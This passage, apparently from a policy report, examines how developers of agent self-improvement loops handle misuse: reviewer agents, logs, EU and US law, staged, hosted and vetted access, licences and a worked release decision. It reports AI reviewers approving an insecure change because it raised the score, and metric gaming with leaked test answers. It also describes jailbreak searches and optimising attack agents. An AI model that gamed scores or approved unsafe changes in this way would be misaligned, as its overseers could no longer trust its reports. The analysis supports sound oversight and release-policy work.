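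In FAPO, by contrast, a separate AI agent reviews every change before the loop tests it, and no person needs to take part. At the start of a run, the proposer records what the task's rules allow it to alter, and the reviewer checks each change against these limits. The reviewer also looks for leaked data, tampering with the scorer and unsafe outside code.

Kassianik and colleagues also restrict the proposer's access to data. It can read individual training examples but gets only the average score for the validation and test sets. This prevents it from writing a rule for one particular test question, whether or not the reviewer would have caught such a rule. Every attempt, including a rejected one, also gets a new file, so users can later trace when a fault was introduced.

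FAPO would be more likely to notice the shortcut in round four because a model reviews the code. However, the AI reviewers in the Self-Improving Coding Agent approved an insecure change because it raised the score. HarnessOpt has a human reviewer, but that person sees too little. A tool could combine the two approaches by having a model review every change and asking the user about any that adds a network connection, touches personal data or removes a check.

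Asking a person to review every change would take a lot of time. At five minutes per review, the 60 versions in a typical Meta-Harness run would take five hours. Autoresearch, which is meant to run overnight without supervision, runs twelve experiments an hour, so a reviewer would have to work all night without a break.

Open Skill Index's *Meta-harness meta-harness-terminal-bench-2* reproduces the instructions that Lee and colleagues give their proposer for the terminal tasks. The proposer must deliver a new version in every round and may not declare the search finished. It may not edit existing agents or the program that runs the loop, or mention any task by name in the code. It should add only advice that would help a person working on many unfamiliar tasks. These are good rules against overfitting, but none requires a person to approve a change.

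### Logs and reports to the developer

Several developers publish records of their experiments. Zhang and colleagues provide everything the models wrote during the paper's Darwin Gödel Machine runs. The Hyperagents logs also include the prompts, tool calls, failed attempts and code changes. Outsiders can use such records to look for tampering, as the study that audited five systems did, without paying to repeat a search.

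The logs can also explain a failure more fully than a table of scores. In one Hyperagents run, a version that predicted whether conferences had accepted papers fell from 61% to 52% accuracy. The program's own notes, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, show that it had begun to accept 94% of papers. According to the notes, phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair" had made the agent too lenient. Someone adapting the tool could learn from this to track how often the agent gives each answer, as well as its accuracy.

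Published logs help people judge the tool, but they cover only the developer's runs, so they don't reveal who is misusing it. When a user starts a new search, the records stay on the user's computer, and a criminal has no reason to share them.

Future AGI is an open-source platform that companies use to test, monitor and protect agents. According to Help Net Security's *Future AGI*, a new installation sends the developer its version and its administrators' email addresses before anyone has signed in. Users can withhold the addresses by changing a setting before they first start the program, but it still sends a smaller report unless they also block the connection.

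These reports could in principle help the developer warn users of a dangerous fault. They would do little to help catch criminals, who can change the setting, block the connection or register with a false address. Honest administrators who overlook the setting give away personal data.

Help Net Security also lists 18 built-in scanners that detect personal data, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and hidden instructions. These can protect outsiders: if the shop used them, the scanner for personal data might stop its agent from revealing a customer's address to a stranger. But the shop runs the software on its own machines, so it can switch the scanners off.

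### Whom the precautions protect

A container protects the user's files from a badly written agent. If it has no open connection to the internet, it can also protect other people from accidents during the search, such as an agent overloading a real site while practising on web pages. The network default in Hyperagents therefore affects other people as well as the user.

None of these precautions restrains a user who means harm. A gang that wants a better agent for breaking into computers will probably also run the search in a container, to protect its own files. It can then take the optimised agent out of the container and use it to attack a bank. The warning about destructive code helps the gang protect itself, and the trial runs spare it from testing versions that crash.

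Approval has the same limit. In HarnessOpt, the user who chose the goal also approves the plan, so a fraudster would approve a good plan for fraud. FAPO's reviewer enforces rules that the user wrote for the task. It would flag an agent for scam messages that had copied the test answers, but its listed checks don't include whether the task itself is harmful.

The safety discussions in the papers have a similar gap. Hyperagents, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't discuss users who choose a harmful goal on purpose. It covers the pace of self-improvement, metric gaming and human prejudice in benchmarks, and warns that the tool will pursue even a badly chosen goal and may make its effects worse. It treats a bad goal as a mistake in benchmark design, which better data and regular review could correct.

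Kassianik and colleagues come closer to the subject by tracing FAPO's method partly to research on jailbreaking, the search for prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. The two fields have borrowed from each other for years. Researchers first searched automatically for short strings of text that made models fail. Others used the same kind of search to make models perform better, and a third group used it to attack chatbots' safeguards. A recent attack tool, Claudini, uses Claude Code in the same cycle of testing, analysis and revision as FAPO.

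Kassianik and colleagues distinguish FAPO from these attacks by its aim. A jailbreak search needs to succeed only once, while FAPO tries to raise the average score over many cases. The published experiments do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't prevent misuse, because the user supplies the scoring rule. A user who gave a point for every successful jailbreak would be using FAPO to search for a method that works on average, which may be more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works once. The researchers note the similarity to jailbreak searches but don't estimate how much their release adds to what such a user could already do.

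### Does general-purpose software need a misuse analysis?

The developers could reply that hardly any general-purpose software comes with an analysis of misuse. Criminals use databases, spreadsheets and programming languages, and nobody expects their maintainers to list the possible crimes. An improvement loop is just as general. Its developer can't foresee every goal users will give it, and a vague warning that the tool could be misused would help no one.

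This reply is convincing for a small loop with harmless examples. Churchill's 110 lines of code add so little to what a programmer could already do that a long analysis would be a waste of time. An analysis also doesn't prevent misuse, and a very detailed one could give a criminal ideas.

The claim that these tools are ordinary software is less convincing for the larger ones. Wei and colleagues' hacking experiment shows that automatic improvement loops can serve harmful ends, and Zhang and colleagues argue in the Hyperagents paper that self-modifying systems raise distinct safety questions. A developer who accepts that argument for accidents can't easily call the tool ordinary software when discussing misuse.

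A developer's analysis of misuse can be useful without predicting every crime. The developer could reverse the aim of a search for safer agents, as Rosser and Foerster did. Another option is to run the improvement loop on a standard set of hacking exercises with an open-weight model, then compare the result with giving the original agent more attempts. Wei and colleagues ran this kind of test cheaply, though one with current models and harder tasks would cost more.

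If the test shows that the loop barely helps, the developer has evidence for releasing it. If the loop helps a great deal, the developer might leave out the adapter for hacking tasks or the agent that the test produced. The test is more worth doing when the tool is stronger and when its examples more closely resemble something a criminal would want.

### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on whoever supplies or uses an AI system for a particular purpose. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone puts them on the market or into use as high-risk systems, they do something the Act prohibits, or they fall under its transparency rules, for example because they interact with people.

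Suppose a recruitment firm downloads a free improvement loop and uses it on an agent that ranks job applicants. The Act treats such ranking as high-risk, so a firm that develops the agent and puts it into use must manage the agent's risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The shop's help desk isn't high-risk, but customers must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI.

Article 25(4) normally requires companies that supply parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help it needs to comply. It exempts anyone who offers tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The recruitment firm therefore can't use the article to demand help from the developer of the free loop, and must find out for itself what the loop did to its agent.

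Recital 89, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reason for this exemption and encourages developers of free tools to document them in widely used formats anyway. Publishing good logs and a list of known faults follows this advice, but recitals create no duties of their own, so a developer who publishes neither isn't breaking the law.

The licence can determine whether these exemptions apply. The Act's introduction describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets people run, copy, change and redistribute the software. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission took the view that a licence forbidding commercial use doesn't qualify. If the same reasoning applies to tools, the Hyperagents licence wouldn't qualify either, and nor would code published without a licence. Zhang and colleagues might still qualify for the Act's separate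 exemption for systems made solely for scientific research.

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and simplify others. Developers therefore need to check the current text and dates. The 2024 Act mainly regulates the finished system and its use, so it places few obligations on someone who publishes a general loop.

The new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, governs who pays when a defective product injures someone. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries have to write it into their own laws by the same date. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

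Suppose a company uses a free loop to improve a home assistant it sells, and the new version erases a customer's family photographs. The customer can claim against the company, because the directive covers the destruction of private data. The volunteer who wrote the loop isn't liable under the directive, so the company bears the risk of using it.

It is harder to say where a commercial activity begins. A university that posts its research code is probably not engaged in one. According to the directive's introduction, software counts as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Future AGI collects administrators' email addresses, which could make its software commercial, depending on how the company uses them.

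If the directive does apply, a supplier can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so a sentence such as "you acknowledge and accept these risks" would not defeat the claim. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a shop's lost business records or purely financial loss. A person who lost savings to a scam agent improved by the tool would therefore have no claim under the directive against the tool's developer, even if the developer had sold the tool.

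Criminal law can apply directly to developers, but only in narrower cases. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to punish people who distribute a program designed mainly for such attacks, if they intend others to use it for that purpose. Publishing a general improvement loop meets neither condition, but someone who used the loop to build an attack agent and offered that agent to criminals could meet both.

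### American export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to other countries, but they have long excluded most published software. A program counts as published once its developer has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. A developer in California who puts an improvement loop on GitHub therefore doesn't need an export licence for each country where someone might download it.

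Exceptions include some encryption software and files for printing guns. The regulations also have a category for software specially designed to control or deliver programs that break into computers, but publishing even this software generally takes it outside their scope. A general improvement loop is far from fitting this category.

Publishing code to everyone can thus be legally simpler than sharing it with a few people. If the Californian developer sends unpublished code to three researchers abroad, the regulations apply to the transfer. The burden is usually small, because ordinary software seldom needs a licence for most countries. It could be larger for a specialised hacking tool, which a developer would have most reason to share selectively.

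Despite the exemption, Americans may not knowingly help with certain foreign weapons programmes, even if the software involved is public. Separate sanctions restrict dealings with some countries and people. These rules concern deliberate help to a known recipient, so they don't require a developer to consider what an unknown person might do with a public repository.

### GitHub and the conferences

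GitHub, where most of these developers publish, explicitly allows dual-use security code and research into vulnerabilities and exploits, and assumes that the people who post such work mean well. It adopted this policy in 2021, after security researchers criticised it for removing a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's email software. The policy forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance by delivering malicious programs from the site.

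GitHub may restrict access to a dual-use project that people abuse very widely, to interrupt an attack that relies on the site. It usually does this by requiring visitors to sign in, and removes projects only as a last resort. A general improvement loop would be well within these rules. Much of the software for testing a company's own defences might be too, which explains why a tool like ARTEX could appear on GitHub.

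GitHub also recommends that owners of dual-use projects describe any potentially harmful content and provide a contact for reports of abuse. The READMEs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents describe the danger to users but list no abuse contact. Adding one would take a few minutes and give a victim or a security company someone to write to.

Conferences can ask for more, because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has researchers complete a checklist that includes questions about harmful effects and safeguards. Its guidance distinguishes between direct and remote risks. Researchers who build a better image generator should mention that people could use it for disinformation, but those who develop a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it would also speed up the training of fake-image models.

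That distinction supports the developers' reply, at least for a loop they have tested only on harmless tasks. A paper that shows the loop improving an attack agent has a much more direct path to harm, and its authors should discuss that path. The checklist's question about safeguards concerns data and models with a high risk of misuse. It gives language models and image generators as examples, so developers of a program that only improves agents could reasonably answer that the question doesn't apply to them.

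Other conferences are easier to satisfy. Since 2024, ICML has asked for a statement on a paper's wider impact, but it offers a standard sentence for authors who see nothing they need to highlight. ICLR, which accepted GEPA for its 2026 conference, requires authors to follow a code of ethics but makes a separate ethics statement optional. Reviewers at all three can raise concerns about a particular paper, and one who knows about the hacking experiments might ask for a similar test of an improvement tool.

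The code is often public before conference reviewers decide on a paper. AI researchers commonly post a paper online when they submit it or earlier, and reviewers take months to decide. In that time others can rebuild the tool, as they did with AlphaEvolve and Meta-Harness. A conference that asks for a misuse analysis at submission can still improve the paper, but it can't count on delaying the release.

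## Releasing part of a tool, or access to it

A developer who worries about misuse can restrict a release instead of publishing everything or nothing. They can leave out parts of the tool, delay them, keep the code on their own servers, give access only to selected people, or attach conditions. A restriction is worthwhile only if it reduces misuse, accidents among honest users, or the speed of AI development enough to justify what honest users lose.

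| Form of release | What it can reduce | What honest users lose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Misuse by people who can't program | Working code and an easy way to check results | Someone publishes a rebuild |
| Optimised agent without the loop | Misuse for new goals, accidents during a search | The means to adapt the agent | The agent itself does harm |
| Loop without sensitive adapters | Misuse by people who can't write an evaluator | Time, for defenders who need the adapter | A coding agent writes the adapter |
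| Delayed or staged release | Misuse during the delay | Months of use | A substitute arrives, or nobody uses the time |
| Hosted access | Misuse that the host recognises | Privacy and freedom to change the loop | Users disguise their goal or go elsewhere |
| Vetted access | Misuse by people who fail the vetting | Access, for people without the right credentials | Copies leak |
| Use-limiting licence | Misuse by firms that fear a lawsuit | Some lawful uses | Criminals ignore it |

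Releasing only part of a tool, or only access to it, does little to slow the leading laboratories, whose staff can build an improvement loop from a good description of the method. To slow them, a developer would have to keep the method secret.

### Leaving out parts

If a developer publishes only a paper, people who can't program must wait for someone else to rebuild the tool, which took days for AlphaEvolve and Meta-Harness, but skilled criminals hardly have to wait. Withholding the code can also make accidents more likely, because outsiders can't run it to find flaws. Roesner and Kohno found the leaked answers in Hyperagents by running the published code. Someone who writes a quick version from the paper may also leave out the container or the protection for the scoring code.

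Lee and colleagues first published their optimised agent without the search loop that produced it. SourcePulse's *meta-harness-tbench2-artifact by stanford-iris-lab* records 596 stars for the repository about a week after its creation, so the agent attracted interest even without the loop. People who use the agent avoid the hazards of running a search and can read the code before they install it. But a terminal agent doesn't help a company that wants a better help desk, and outsiders can't test the search method without rebuilding it.

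If a search produced an attack agent, the agent itself would be the worst part to publish, because people who could never run a search themselves could still use it. It could also become the starting point of another search. Lee and colleagues, for example, started theirs from an existing harness called Terminus-KIRA.

A developer can instead publish the loop without the adapters for sensitive tasks, such as the code that connects it to hacking challenges. People with other goals lose nothing, but a skilled attacker would need little extra work to connect the loop to such challenges, as Wei and colleagues' experiment showed. Collections of hacking challenges with automatic scoring are already public. Leaving out the adapters mainly stops people who can run a program but can't write one.

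Agent Optimizer, a hosted tool described in Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026), can already write test tasks and scoring criteria from an agent's instructions. A coding agent may soon do something similar for an attacker, but the attacker would still need a realistic practice system to find out whether the attacks work.

### What GPT-2 taught about delay

The best-known staged release is GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

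OpenAI and its partners used the nine months for research. They found that readers considered the larger models' text fairly credible and that extremist groups could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Meanwhile, two graduate students at Brown University trained their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it in August. Anyone who badly wanted such a model therefore had to wait six months rather than nine. The delay may explain the lack of misuse, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was never good enough to interest many criminals, since no known wave of misuse followed the full release either.

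A delay would probably gain less time for an agent-improvement tool, since a programmer can rebuild a simple loop in days at almost no cost. A loop also has no smaller versions to release first. Its developer could instead stage the release by user, starting with people who defend the systems that the tool might help to attack. The GPT-2 partners had specific questions to answer during the delay. A developer who copies the approach should decide in advance what to test and which results would change the plan. Otherwise, honest users will wait months for no benefit.

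### Hosted access

Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026. The customer supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. Google's models propose new versions, and the customer tests them and returns only the scores. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius explain that the evaluator can run anywhere, so a company can keep its test data private. AlphaEvolve improves many kinds of programs, so it could also improve an agent's harness, which is itself a program.

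The payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 versions of a training program in three weeks and doubled the rate at which it could process data. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that all the performance figures come from Google or its customers and that the announcement gives no price.

This arrangement protects privacy but makes misuse harder to recognise. Google can read the starting program and the proposed changes, but it doesn't know what the scores measure. Suppose a gang wants a program that picks out likely fraud victims from a list of names. The gang could describe the program as a marketing model and return only a score for each version.

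Microsoft runs the whole loop in its own cloud. Its Agent Optimizer rewrites an agent's instructions, reusable procedures and tool descriptions, and can compare different models. Because the tasks, criteria and answers all pass through Microsoft's service, the company could spot a suspicious goal more easily than Google can, but honest customers also have to trust it with more data.

Microsoft has also limited access to Agent Optimizer. It launched the tool as a private preview on 3 June 2026 and promised a public preview within 30 days. In its June documentation, Microsoft required customers to apply for access and advised them not to rely on the tool for live services. The tool was still in preview on 10 August, according to The AI Wire's *Microsoft's Foundry Agent Optimizer reads failure traces to tune agent configuration* (2026).

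Hosting doesn't remove the hazards for honest users. Microsoft warns that the agent makes real calls to outside services during each test. If the shop tested its original agent and four new versions on 15 refund requests, they could issue up to 75 real refunds. Victor Dibia, who helped build the tool, recommends test environments without side effects, human review of new versions and a gradual rollout of the winning version, according to QCon AI.

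The score can also be misleading. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the recommended version raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowers the share of individual checks passed from 83% to 80%. In the launch example, the tool writes six criteria for a customer support agent, and "safety boundaries" gets only 3 of the 33 points. If the score is a weighted average, an agent that ignored those boundaries completely could still score 0.91.

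### Structured access and who decides

The general argument for hosting comes from *Structured Access* (2022) by Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher. Until then, the debate had mostly been about which code and models to publish. Shevlane pointed out that people can also use a system through a service, without having a copy. A developer who keeps control of the system can forbid dangerous uses while allowing safe ones. This works only if users can't get around the rules by modifying or reverse-engineering the system, so Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to provide this kind of access.

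The argument is stronger for large models than for improvement loops. Few people can afford to train a rival to a leading model, so whoever hosts one controls something scarce. Many people could build a simple loop from its public description, so hosting it mainly protects the details that the description leaves out.

Critics object that structured access lets private companies decide who may do research. Roesner and Kohno deliberately taught agents to write insecure code, and a monitoring system could easily mistake such work for an attack. A company may also have reasons to refuse a study that could embarrass it. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site, saying that they had broken its privacy rules. In 2024, AI researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend people for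 good-faith safety research.

A host could publish its criteria for granting access, let an outside panel hear appeals and give researchers a version whose prompts they can change. That would answer part of the objection, although the company could still end the arrangement at any time. That control matters less when researchers have an alternative. A researcher whom Google turned away from AlphaEvolve could use OpenEvolve, but someone who wants to study a loop that exists only inside one company would have no substitute.

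### Vetted access for security work

Vetting has the clearest purpose in security, where attackers and defenders want the same tool and the main way to tell them apart is by who they are. Anthropic's tiers for its bug-finding models combine vetting with hosting. This is less risky than giving selected people a copy of the code, because the company can close an account that someone abuses.

The sellers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, screened their customers, but criminals obtained copies, removed the licence checks and used the program in ransomware attacks for years. In 2024, an international police operation led to the shutdown of 593 internet addresses linked to such copies. Fortra, which sells the program, reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra regained some control after the leak, but this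 took years of work by companies and police, which a university group could hardly organise.

Vetting also excludes some of the people who most need help. A volunteer who maintains an important open-source program may have no employer to confirm the request, while a bank's security team can quickly produce the required documents.

### Licences that limit use

Hyperagents is licensed under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, according to Mintlify. The licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. Meta lists the paper by Zhang and colleagues under "open source", although the standard definition of that term rules out bans on commercial use.

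Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a related tool that plans and runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them, illustrates a narrower condition. According to hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, the second version has a custom licence that requires anyone who publishes its output to disclose that an AI wrote it. bhanneke's *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)* also lists the first version under a licence that isn't a recognised open-source one. In March 2026, however, the developers listed both versions under Apache 2.0, which doesn't require this disclosure.

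The accounts may describe copies from different dates, so users should read the licence file that came with their own copy. A developer normally can't withdraw Apache 2.0 from people who follow its terms. A restriction added later binds only those who take the newer version.

The disclosure duty at least addresses a harm that this tool makes more likely, which is people passing off automated research as their own. It may add little in practice, because researchers already have to declare their use of AI when they submit articles, as Riehle pointed out in a debate about a similar clause (*Notice requirement for model output*, 2025). The duty would matter more for papers posted online without review.

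Other licences forbid a list of harmful uses. One is the Responsible AI Source Code License, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Reponsible AI Source Code License v1.1* (2022) classes as free of charge but proprietary. Such licences are popular for models, and by January 2024 more than 40,000 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had one of this kind. These licences give a cautious developer an option between unrestricted release and no release, and grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms.

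License clauses that restrict how a tool may be used are hard to enforce. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers need better ways to find out whether users obey them. This is even harder when an improvement loop runs on the user's own computer, because its developer will rarely hear of a violation. The threat of a copyright claim would also do little to deter a gang that already risks prison for fraud.

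### The model provider as a checkpoint

Perhaps the companies that supply the models are better placed to stop misuse than the people who publish the loops. Many loops call a commercial model by default. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code as the proposer, and Hyperagents uses OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the user picks another model, according to Mintlify. The provider can refuse a request or close an account whichever loop the customer runs, even an unpublished one. Legitimate users, such as the shop improving its help desk, can carry on.

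A provider can also learn a lot about the customer's goal, because the records that a proposer reads pass through the provider's servers. For example, records of an agent trying to break into a computer are easy to distinguish from records of help desk work.

But they could be legitimate security tests. Suppose 10,000 customers run loops on hacking exercises and 50 of them are criminals. A monitor that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 45 criminals and 199 honest customers. Fewer than one in five flagged accounts would belong to a criminal. The provider would have to check identities and purposes before closing accounts, so it would be deciding who may do security research, as the host of a structured-access service does.

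Open-weight models let users avoid the provider. Hyperagents accepts any model that works with LiteLLM, a program that gives many models a common interface, including models on the user's own machine. Users can switch models by changing one setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed with Hyperagents in Roesner and Kohno's tests, but Microsoft lists it among the models that can propose changes in Agent Optimizer. Rewriting an agent's instructions is probably easier than rewriting a whole program. A criminal whom Microsoft rejected could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro elsewhere.

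Closing an account also does little to stop illegally resold access if the reseller spreads buyers over many stolen accounts, because the buyers just move to another. But a long search is easier to notice than a few questions, because it makes thousands of requests and the account's rightful owner may see the bill.

The provider may also have little time to act. Yang and colleagues used a commercial proposer to build a harness for a small open-weight model. A criminal who did the same would need the provider only during the search, before committing any crime.

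The model provider can be a useful check on misuse of demanding loops that only the best commercial models can run, but it is a weak check on simple loops. It can do little about a published attack agent that runs well on an open-weight model, so the developer of such an agent can't rely on the provider to prevent misuse.

### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a university group has built a general optimiser with adapters for customer service, spreadsheets and security tasks. The security adapter connects the optimiser to practice networks that an agent tries to break into. The group also has the logs of every run and an optimised attack agent from its experiments. All figures below are invented.

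The group first measures what its work adds. It takes the best public attack agent, runs it on a current open-weight model and tests several versions on 100 practice systems that the search never used:

| Version of the agent | Systems broken into, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Public agent, one attempt | 40 |
| Public agent, two attempts | 49 |
| Improved with the best public loop, one attempt | 46 |
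| Improved with the group's loop, one attempt | 55 |

With the group's loop, an agent succeeds on nine more systems than with the best public loop. Only people who have an evaluator for hacking can get that gain, and the skilled ones could rebuild the loop from the paper. Withholding the code would therefore prevent little misuse, and it would leave many shops and offices without a better tool. The group decides to publish the paper, the loop and the two harmless adapters. It adds a test for leaks of personal data and a container that can reach only the model provider. It chooses an ordinary open-source licence so that the shops can use the tool.

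The attack agent breaks into 15 more systems than the best public one, and anyone could use it without running a search. The group keeps it private, along with the logs of the security runs, because another search could start from them. The paper reports the scores in the table but not the changes that produced them.

The security adapter is the hardest part to judge. The group estimates that 40 defensive teams want it and that each would need three weeks to write its own, a total of 120 weeks of work. Fifteen skilled criminal groups could also write one in three weeks. Another 100 groups could run the adapter but not write it.

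If the group publishes the adapter, all of these people get it at once. If it vets applicants, it expects 30 defensive teams to pass after waiting a week each, and the other ten to have to write their own adapters. In total, defenders would then spend 30 weeks waiting and 30 weeks working. In return, vetting delays the 15 skilled criminal groups by three weeks and keeps the adapter from the 100 others until a substitute appears.

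The group decides this is worth doing despite the drawbacks, mainly because of those 100 groups. It asks a national cybersecurity agency to help check applicants, publishes its criteria, promises an answer within a week and names someone outside the university to hear appeals. It also checks the export rules before sending unpublished code abroad.

Different test results would have led to a different decision. If the loop had helped the agent break into only one or two more systems, vetting would hardly be worth the trouble. If it had enabled a cheap open-weight model to break into 90 of the 100 systems, the group should have warned defenders before releasing the code or the details of the method. The group would have less reason to hold back the adapter if a coding agent could write an equally good one in an hour, and it can test this before deciding.

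The group will review the decision after six months, or sooner if someone publishes a comparable adapter. If its own adapter leaks and spreads among criminals, the group will publish the code, because withholding it would then keep it only from honest teams.
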